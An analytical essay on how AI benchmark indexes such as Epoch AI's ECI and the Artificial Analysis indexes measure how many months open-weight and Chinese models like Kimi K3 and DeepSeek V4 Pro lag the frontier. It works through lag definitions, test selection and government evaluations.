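The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is much easier to understand, because it is a weighted average of test scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Individual tests make up between 5% and 15% of the index. GDP.pdf, which tests reading long professional documents, has the lowest weight, and FrontierCode 2.0 has the highest.

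One of the nine, AA-Briefcase, is a set of long office projects, scored partly through head-to-head comparisons judged by other AI models. The result is an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts for the average by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. Any model rated 2,500 or higher therefore gets the maximum score. Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so later comparisons don't change its total.

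Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice matters a lot for models that do much better in some areas than others. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. With equal weights, the total is 26.0. A law firm might give half the weight to knowledge work and split the rest equally, which would raise the total to 30.9. A laboratory that gave half the weight to science instead would get 21.7.

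The bigger limitation is that totals are only comparable within one version of the index, so a chart that spans several versions can make it look as if AI has got worse. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, AIME and MATH-500 as the index's seven tests. Only Humanity's Last Exam is still in the index, as a revised set of 1,000 questions. Scores drop each time harder tests are added. datamager noticed that the top score had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 by the time of GPT-5.6. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November 2026 with 65, which is still lower than the best score from the time of GPT-5.

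Artificial Analysis uses a separate measure, the Progress Index, for charts that compare models across release dates. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an IRT estimate of general capability, based on the company's own tests. The company keeps its Intelligence Index for ranking current models. That seems sensible, since someone choosing a model today doesn't need a score that is comparable with GPT-4's.

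### Choices that change the result

In IRT, a program works out how much each benchmark counts, but people still choose the benchmarks, so the result may be less neutral than it looks. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Their method also uses each benchmark's overall score, whereas standard IRT uses the answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would therefore make it count about twice as much, even with the same questions and answers. A weighted average has the advantage that its weights are published, so people can dispute them.

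IRT handles missing scores better than a weighted average does. A weighted average needs a result on every test, so Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. The ECI can be calculated from only a few results, but if a developer publishes only its best ones, its model will look better than it is. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones.

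Refusals are harder to score. Claude Fable 5's filters passed some questions to Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this affected about 8% of the tasks in its index. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included such answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. The first is closer to what a customer would get, but neither shows what Fable 5 could have done if it had answered those questions itself.

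Refitting can move a model's score by several points. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2 at 134.9 in an early version of the ECI that covered 147 models, and at 140.6 in the September 2026 data. GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the gap between them shrank from 15.1 points to 9.4, although neither model had changed. At 14 points a year, the 5.7-point revision equals nearly five months of progress, about as long as Kimi K2.6's backward lag.

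The published margins reflect the noise in the results available at the time and don't allow for the shifts that new benchmarks can cause. OpenAI's o3 was at about 144 in the early version and is at 147.1 in Epoch AI's later figures, where its 90% margin starts at 145.3, so the old estimate is outside the new margin.

Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because hardly any models have done well on them yet. If later results show that a benchmark was easier than it seemed, the scores of the models that did well on it will fall. The record of 174 that Bogaart and colleagues reported for Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore more likely to change than an older model's score.

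datamager built an index that avoids revisions altogether. It also uses IRT, but once a model has a score, that score never changes, and new models are placed relative to the old ones. This keeps charts stable. It also means that an early mistake stays in the index for good and can distort the scores of later models. Refitting seems the better choice for measuring a lag, as long as all the scores come from the same dated version.

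Sources also disagree about whether the points on these scales are evenly spaced. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ and argues that the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. The criticism is fair, because we could stretch the top half of the ability scale, bend the S-shaped curves to match, and predict exactly the same test scores.

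The choice of units can change how a trend looks. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year means that time horizons grow 7.6-fold each year, so the same progress is a straight line when plotted in those units and an exponential curve when plotted as time horizons. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, at least when the differences are larger than the margins of error.

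All these scales reduce a model to one number. This works fairly well because models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. Amin found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and GPQA Diamond, which tests science. But a model can still be much better at one than the other. Its coding score alone can be used to predict its science score only to within about 16 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence.

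Models from the same company share some of these differences. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves working out where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly general ability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

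Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a partial remedy. It keeps the benchmark difficulties from the main index but recalculates each model's ability from its results in one field, such as mathematics. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but less well on other tests. However, Epoch AI scales each field's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the main index, so they can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

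## How is a gap in scores turned into months behind?

When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, it scored 5.2 ECI points below Claude Fable 5, the best public model that day. Few readers know how large a five-point gap is, so analysts usually convert it into months, as either a backward or a forward lag. The two lags can differ by months, and even estimates of the backward lag can differ if analysts treat release dates differently.

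### Two curves and two lags

On a graph with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the frontier and the follower each have a rising curve, with the frontier's above the follower's. The score gap is the vertical distance between the curves at today's date. The backward lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's position today left to the frontier's curve. The forward lag is the horizontal distance from the frontier's position today right to the follower's curve.

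Let G(t) be the best score the follower has reached by date t, just as F(t) is the frontier's. The backward lag B and the forward lag A are the lengths of time that satisfy

F(t − B) = G(t)

G(t + A) = F(t)

If the follower repeats the frontier's progress exactly, only later, both lags equal the delay, whatever the shape of the curves. When the curves are straight lines, exact repetition makes them parallel.

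Straight lines with different slopes give different lags. If the score gap is g points,

B = g / (the frontier's pace)

A = g / (the follower's pace)

If the gap is 7 points and the frontier gains 14 points a year, the backward lag is six months. A follower that gains 21 points a year will reach today's frontier in four months, while one that gains 10.5 points a year will need eight. A follower that has stopped improving will never reach it, but its backward lag today is still six months.

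The backward lag also doesn't reflect the leader's latest release. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6, the score gap jumped, but Moonshot's backward lag rose by only those three days, as it would have if OpenAI had released nothing. The forward lag does respond, because each new frontier model raises the score the follower has to reach.

Nobody can measure a forward lag until the follower reaches the leader's level. When GPT-5 raised the frontier to 150 on 7 August 2025, Moonshot's best model had a backward lag of 233 days. Moonshot passed 150 with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, so its forward lag was 256 days. The two lags were close because Moonshot had improved at roughly the frontier's pace. For levels that no follower has reached, the forward lag is a forecast. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, projected that Chinese developers would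 take about 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the backward lag from the same kind of trend line was only six months. Most published figures are backward lags, and an unexplained "months behind" nearly always refers to one.

### When progress comes in steps

The real frontier rises in steps, and a follower's score usually falls between two of them. Kimi K3 scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex raised the frontier to 156.2 on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6 on 5 March. No frontier model scored exactly 157.3, so an analyst has to decide which date to count from.

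Counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, the frontier model that scores just above Kimi K3, gives a lag of 133 days. This is the usual rule and the easiest to defend, because on 5 March the public could use a model at least as good as Kimi K3. But it tends to understate the lag. GPT-5.4 Pro is better than Kimi K3, so if progress inside the leading companies was fairly smooth, they had probably reached Kimi K3's level some time earlier.

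Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the frontier model just below Kimi K3, gives 161 days. This overstates the lag, because the frontier had not yet reached Kimi K3's level. A compromise is to draw a straight line between the two frontier models and see when it crosses Kimi K3's score of 157.3, which gives 148 days.

The third approach is to fit a trend line to many frontier releases. Epoch AI's line crosses 157.3 around 10 February, 156 days before Kimi K3 came out. scaling01 fits one line to American models and another to Chinese ones, then measures the distance between the lines. This treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing. But the answer depends on the kind of curve the analyst fits. A trend line also hides sudden changes, since a model much better than its predecessors moves the line only a little. scaling01 acknowledges that this could be unfair to Kimi K3.

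The rules can also give different estimates of how quickly a follower is catching up. Here are their results for two Moonshot models released a year apart, calculated from Epoch AI's September data.

| Count from | Kimi K2, 12 July 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model just above | 207 days (o1) | 133 days (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 74 days |
| Frontier model just below | 303 days (o1-mini) | 161 days (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 142 days |
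| Straight line between the two | 240 days | 148 days | 92 days |
| Epoch AI's trend line | 219 days | 156 days | 63 days |

Moonshot gained on the frontier under every rule, by between two months and nearly five. Most of the difference comes from Kimi K2. Its score falls between those of o1-mini and o1, which OpenAI released 96 days apart in late 2024. The models scoring just above and below Kimi K3 came out only 28 days apart, so the choice of rule matters much less for K3.

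The usual rule is also unstable when frontier releases are far apart. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, came out on 20 January 2025 with an ECI score of 139.7. The first frontier model to score higher was o1, released 34 days earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the same rule to Artificial Analysis' Progress Index and got a lag of 130 days, which goes back to the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. On the ECI, both of those models score a few points lower than DeepSeek-R1. A modest difference in scores between the two indexes therefore changed the measured lag from about one month to about four.

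### A lag that grows without any change in the model

On 3 December 2026, Raschka compared the best open-weight models with Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Progress Index with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The same model, with the same score, had been 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights.

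The extra 29 days are simply the time between the two measurements. As long as the follower releases nothing better, its level stays the same and so does the date when the frontier first reached it. If r is the date of its last improvement,

B(t) = B(r) + (t − r)

A graph of the lag looks like the teeth of a saw. It rises slowly, then drops whenever the follower releases a model that matches a more recent frontier model.

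Amazon's open-weight model Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Ergo's lag was 175 days at its release and 177 days when Raschka made the comparison two days later. Amazon's and Moonshot's lags both grow by a day each day, so the 84-day difference between them will stay the same until one of them releases something better.

Lags measured on release day understate how far behind a follower is on average. Moonshot's four releases from Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.6 were an average of 184 days behind when they came out. Averaged over every day from the release of Kimi K2 to that of Kimi K3, Moonshot's lag was 233 days. Someone who always used the best Moonshot model during that year was, on average, seven weeks further behind than the release-day average.

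If a company releases a better model every P days, its average lag is about P/2 days longer than its lag on release days. The difference is about two weeks for a company that releases every month and three months for one that releases every six months.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes the most favourable selection. The chart covers only the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every open-weight model before them, and it measures each one at release. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, their lags run from 2.2 to 9.8 months. These are reasonable estimates of how far behind the best open-weight models were when they came out. They don't show how far behind open-weight models were on a typical day.

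The start date also needs care. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, twelve days before the weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore 52 days behind for a paying customer, 64 for someone who wanted to download it, and 93 for someone choosing a model in early December. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mixed these up when it reported that the model had reached the American level "within 93 days". Moonshot had done it in 52, and the other 41 days passed after the model was already available to customers.

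### The launch of Kimi K3

The day after Kimi K3 came out, the American news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. A second Axios article, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, softened the claim slightly to "all but erased".

Both articles relied heavily on Arena's ranking for front-end coding, in which people vote on web pages that models build. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was rated 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the ranking. By Arena's usual formula, its 48-point lead over Claude Fable 5 means winning about 57% of votes between the two. That lead is real, but it only covers front-end coding. The Decoder also reports that Kimi K3 scored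 about 39% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models scored close to 90%.

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. None tested cybersecurity or long documents, and they included little serious mathematics.

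Even with better-chosen tests, nobody could have turned these counts into a lag. Kimi K3 won most of its comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was seven days old, and lost most of those with Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so the counts suggest that Moonshot was both less than a week behind and more than five weeks behind. Measuring a lag requires a single scale and a record of when the frontier reached different scores on it.

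On the ECI, Kimi K3's lag behind the frontier has to be counted from 5 March, when GPT-5.4 Pro passed 157.7. Opus 4.8 came out later and scores 157.7, less than half a point above Kimi K3, so it was never at the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) called Kimi K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but counting from the release of Opus 4.8, 49 days before Kimi K3, would make Moonshot look only seven weeks behind.

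scaling01 calculated the lag properly on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 came between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which puts its backward lag between 1.2 and 1.6 months. The trend lines on the same index were 2.9 months apart. They gave a longer lag because Kimi K3 had done better than earlier Chinese releases would have predicted, and a single model can't show whether that was a lasting change or an exception.

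The ECI did not yet include Kimi K3, so scaling01 first estimated its ECI score from its score on the Artificial Analysis index. Scores on that index must fall between 0 and 100, while ECI scores have no limits. scaling01 therefore converted the Artificial Analysis scores to log-odds before fitting a straight line between the two indexes. The conversion cut the average error by 37% compared with using the raw scores. The estimated ECI score was 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0.

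Epoch AI then published its first test results for the model. From these and Moonshot's own results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2). That placed the model between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on the version of the scale then in use, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Using the trend lines instead gave a lag of 6.1 months. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi noted that the preliminary score was exactly on the trend for Chinese models, which suggests that Moonshot had progressed about as much as expected.

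Epoch AI later published a score of 157.3, which was 1.8 points higher. It was closer to the rough conversion than to the direct calculation, which scaling01 had expected to be more accurate. Kimi K3 was still between the same two OpenAI models, so the range stayed at 4.4 to 5.3 months, but the estimate within it fell from about 5.3 months to 4.9.

Raschka's figure is between those from the two indexes. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days, or just over three months, behind when its weights came out. Agent tasks and short coding tasks made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time, by scaling01's count. The ECI is the better guide to general ability because it draws on the widest range of tests, and it puts Kimi K3 between four and five and a half months behind at launch. Even that range looks too precise given the error margin of Kimi K3's own score.

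So Moonshot had not erased the American lead, although its lag on the ECI fell overnight from 239 days to 133. Headlines report sudden changes partly because a follower's lag always falls on launch day and rarely makes the news while it is growing. Governments also care about more than general ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models on cybersecurity.

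### Average lags for open-weight models

One launch can be unusual, so averages over many months are more informative. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind the frontier since January 2023, with an average score gap of 7 points. In May 2026, it put the lag since January 2026 at four months and the gap at 8 points. There is only weak evidence that the gap is widening.

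The October estimate, 3.5 months before rounding, has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later figure. It also covers periods when the gap was very different. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 was released. A few months later, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

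Epoch AI also changed its method. For the October estimate, it measured how long after the frontier open-weight models reached each score level, then averaged over the levels. For the May estimate, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, measured how long before that day the frontier had last been no better than that model, and averaged over the days. The May figure therefore counts the lag as it grows between open-weight releases, which makes it more useful for someone judging how far behind they will be on an ordinary day.

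Both methods can count a follower as having caught up even when its score is lower. DeepSeek-V2 counted as having matched GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126, because the difference was within the margin of error. In the May analysis, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous threshold.

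Epoch AI reports that the average lag rises from four months to six if the open-weight model's central score has to be higher. That is a bigger change than the one between October and May. The score gap also fits better with the longer lag. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year,

12 × 8 / 14 ≈ 6.9 months

which is nearer to six than to four. Four months is a fair answer to the question of how recently open-weight models might have been level with the frontier. For the most likely distance, six months is the better figure.

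On 1 September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed its level 180 days earlier, so the lag under the stricter rule was again about six months. The score gap was only 5.2 points, compared with the spring average of 8. No model had raised the frontier since Claude Fable 5 in June, and over those twelve weeks Moonshot had narrowed the score gap while each passing day added to its lag.

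Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026 covers only cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the closed models that led in that area. Raschka's December figure of 93 days is newer and more general, but it comes from a different index and describes a single day. Comparing it with Epoch AI's six months therefore doesn't show that open-weight models halved their lag.

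## Why does the same model look two months behind on some tests and eight on others?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. A week later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own tests and put the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI read the scores DeepSeek had published as putting V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

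In its technical report, DeepSeek (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind, not two, and wrote that it fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning. In the company's internal tests of agent tasks, V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. It had the best score in only 3 of the 22 rows of DeepSeek's main comparison table. The two organisations' estimates of the lag are therefore closer than two months and eight, but their test results give quite different impressions of the same model.

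### What CAISI tested

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. It committed to the suite in advance, so it couldn't pick tests after seeing which ones made V4 Pro look bad. Two are held out, meaning their questions aren't public. One is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, though a few outside organisations may have seen that set. The other is PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

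A badly configured model can score well below its real level. CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning effort, then checked the set-up by repeating a test DeepSeek had run, GPQA Diamond. The model scored 90%, compared with the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported.

| Test | Field | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | In DeepSeek's report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
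| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% | No |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% | No |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% | No |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% | Yes |
| OTIS Mock AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% | No |
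| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% | No |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% | No |
| **Overall rating** | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 | |

CAISI calculated the overall ratings with the simplest version of IRT, giving each field equal weight and each benchmark equal weight within its field. An extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds are higher by a factor of

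3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance, which makes its odds 12.5 times V4 Pro's. In the table, GPT-5.5's odds are only four to five times V4 Pro's even on the three tests with the widest gaps, mainly because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro's chances on three tasks are 90%, 50% and 10%, an average of 50%. Multiplying the odds on each task by 12.5 gives GPT-5.5 chances of 99%, 93% and 58%, an average of 83%. The odds calculated from the average score therefore rise only fivefold.

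CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag by placing it on a chart of 35 models and comparing it with the best American models over time. V4 Pro's rating has a statistical margin of only 28 points either way, but that doesn't account for the choice of tests. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the usual IRT tools were designed for data with more test-takers and far fewer questions.

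### Which tests count

V4 Pro is well behind Opus 4.6 on three of CAISI's nine benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report includes none of the three, but they make up half the weight in CAISI's rating. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cybersecurity test and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test, so each gets a fifth of the weight. PortBench gets a tenth. If all nine benchmarks had counted equally, the three would have made up a third.

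V4 Pro scores fairly close to Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, the two benchmarks that both organisations used, whichever one ran the test. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from which tests each one included.

There is only weak evidence that DeepSeek hid its bad results. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, because CAISI hasn't released it. It did publish several clear losses for V4 Pro, which scored 67.9% to GPT-5.4's 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working at a computer's command line. DeepSeek's report also omits four CAISI tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 (FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests), though a company looking only for flattering benchmarks would have had good reason to include them.

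The near parity in mathematics is limited evidence that V4 Pro has caught up, because every model in CAISI's table scored at least 90% on all three contests. On Apex, a harder set of competition problems in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro solved 38.3%, GPT-5.4 54.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.9%. If CAISI had used Apex instead of these contests, it would have found a longer lag in mathematics too.

### Public and private tests

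V4 Pro may also do better on some tests than others because its training data contained test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Without using any of a public benchmark's questions, developers can still train a model on many tasks that resemble it. Both practices raise the score more than they raise the model's ability on other work, and both are harder with a private test.

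Open-weight models trail by more on private tests. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, mostly using scores that Epoch AI had collected, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. For each benchmark, the researchers chose a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first reached each level to when an open-weight model did. The comparison uses about 110 such measurements.

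Training towards public tests is a plausible reason for the difference, but private and public benchmarks also differ in other ways that would make the private lag look too long. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning tests are private, so some of the longer lag may come from the subject. Testers also often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty host can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, which might have helped its closed models.

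CAISI's table includes a public test of software engineering, SWE-bench Verified, and a private one, PortBench. V4 Pro scores 74% on the public test and 44% on the private one, while Opus 4.6 drops less, from 79% to 60%. But GPT-5.4 Mini, a closed model from OpenAI, drops about as much as V4 Pro, from 73% to 41%, so anyone who treats V4 Pro's drop as proof that DeepSeek trained its model for the public test would have to conclude the same about OpenAI.

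A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones better. Amin's figures showed that SWE-bench Verified barely separated the best coding models any more. V4 Pro and Mini also tie at 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI assembled from 285 hard hacking challenges on a university's training platform. OpenAI could have trained Mini towards public tests as well, so contamination remains possible, but CAISI's results can be explained without it.

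Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to credit their results to this alone, because the models are strong and do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests. He still finds them less robust in use. For example, they handle long inputs less well, and he has to restart their agent sessions more often.

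### Tools and token limits

A model working as an agent needs a harness (the software, tools and prompts around it) and a limit on how much it can read and write. DeepSeek let V4 Pro take up to 500 steps on each SWE-bench Verified task and reported a score of 80.6%. CAISI used a general-purpose agent with a limit of 500,000 tokens, by its own weighted count, and got 74%. Switching off V4 Pro's reasoning made about as much difference in DeepSeek's tests, lowering the score to 73.6%.

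CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably, it thinks, because of its prompt, harness and token limit. Opus 4.6's score dropped less, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79% in CAISI's test. The different testing conditions therefore widened the gap between the two models from 0.2 points to about five.

Five points is too little to explain the other gaps. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles a model can solve without any tools. Britain's AI Security Institute also checked whether its own token limit was too tight. In the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models had up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short hacking task. The institute then allowed 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of tasks, and each open-weight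 model still matched the same closed models as before.

However, limiting tokens instead of money puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage. A 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's long exercises cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 Mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. The practical lag could be shorter than eight months for a buyer with a fixed budget and work that is easy to check.

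### Lags in different fields

AISI's tests provide the best evidence that V4 Pro's lag depends on the task, because one organisation tested it on two kinds of work in the same field. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro didn't get as far in that attack as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led in cybersecurity. V4 Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on the long exercise.

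Neither DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks nor a difference between testers can explain that result. But AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model, showed a similar pattern when CAISI tested it against GPT-5 in late 2025. The two were almost level on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, at 89.3% and 89.8%, and Kimi was slightly ahead on the SMT mathematics contest. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Cybench is public, so that gap can't be due to secret questions.

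Kimi K3 was only about five months behind on the ECI in July 2026, but weak at developing attacks. UK AISI / CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent security flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

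On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best publicly released closed models completed it six or seven times, although the institutes had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers face. The institutes did not convert these results into months. Their overall cybersecurity estimate for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error.

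Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3's lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, longer than the four-month general average it reported in May. The generous rule behind the four-month figure may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also reports a similar lag, about seven months, on a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly.

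The lag in a field can also change over time. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind in cybersecurity, but that the lag had shrunk to four to seven months by mid-2026. The newer figure doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI has measured.

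### Objections to CAISI's estimate

Outsiders can't check CAISI's private tests, so they wouldn't know if PortBench contained faulty tasks or a marking rule that happens to suit American models. CAISI has promised a fuller description, but outsiders won't be able to rerun the test unless it releases the tasks as well.

We can check some of the evidence, though. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-2, gives Opus 4.6 about 69% and GPT-5.5 about 85%. Both scores are about six points higher than CAISI's, which averages the tasks differently, but the gap between the models is the same. Without the two held-out tests, V4 Pro still trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points in cybersecurity, but the remaining comparison is much closer, so the eight-month figure depends heavily on tests the public can't inspect.

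CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government has an interest in showing that its country leads. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda. CAISI committed to the suite in advance, which limits how much an agenda could affect the scores, but it still chose the benchmarks and the equal weighting of the five fields. It also published findings that help DeepSeek, including V4 Pro's low costs and its rank as the best Chinese model CAISI had tested. DeepSeek has an interest in the opposite result.

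The Decoder also contrasts CAISI's chart, on which the American lead appears to grow, with Artificial Analysis' index, on which it has stayed fairly steady. CAISI writes that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, but doesn't claim that the lead is growing. V4 Pro's results alone can't show whether it is, and other evidence is mixed. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag of open-weight models had grown since January 2025, while AISI found that it had shrunk in cybersecurity.

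### A gap of 2.7%

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, gives a much smaller number. It concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena's public ranking in March 2026, a month before V4 Pro came out. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

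A percentage of an Arena rating has no real meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though no votes had changed. By Arena's usual formula, the difference of 39 points means that visitors would prefer the American model's reply about 56% of the time. Even with a preference that small, the models could still differ greatly on hard tasks.

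We can also convert the 39 points into time. Stanford HAI puts the top American model at 1,405 in February 2025, so the best rating rose 98 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 a month. At that pace, 39 points is roughly five months, and DeepSeek's best model at the time, with 1,424 points, was more than ten months behind. These are rough estimates, but they show that a gap of 2.7% and a lag of many months can describe the same ratings.

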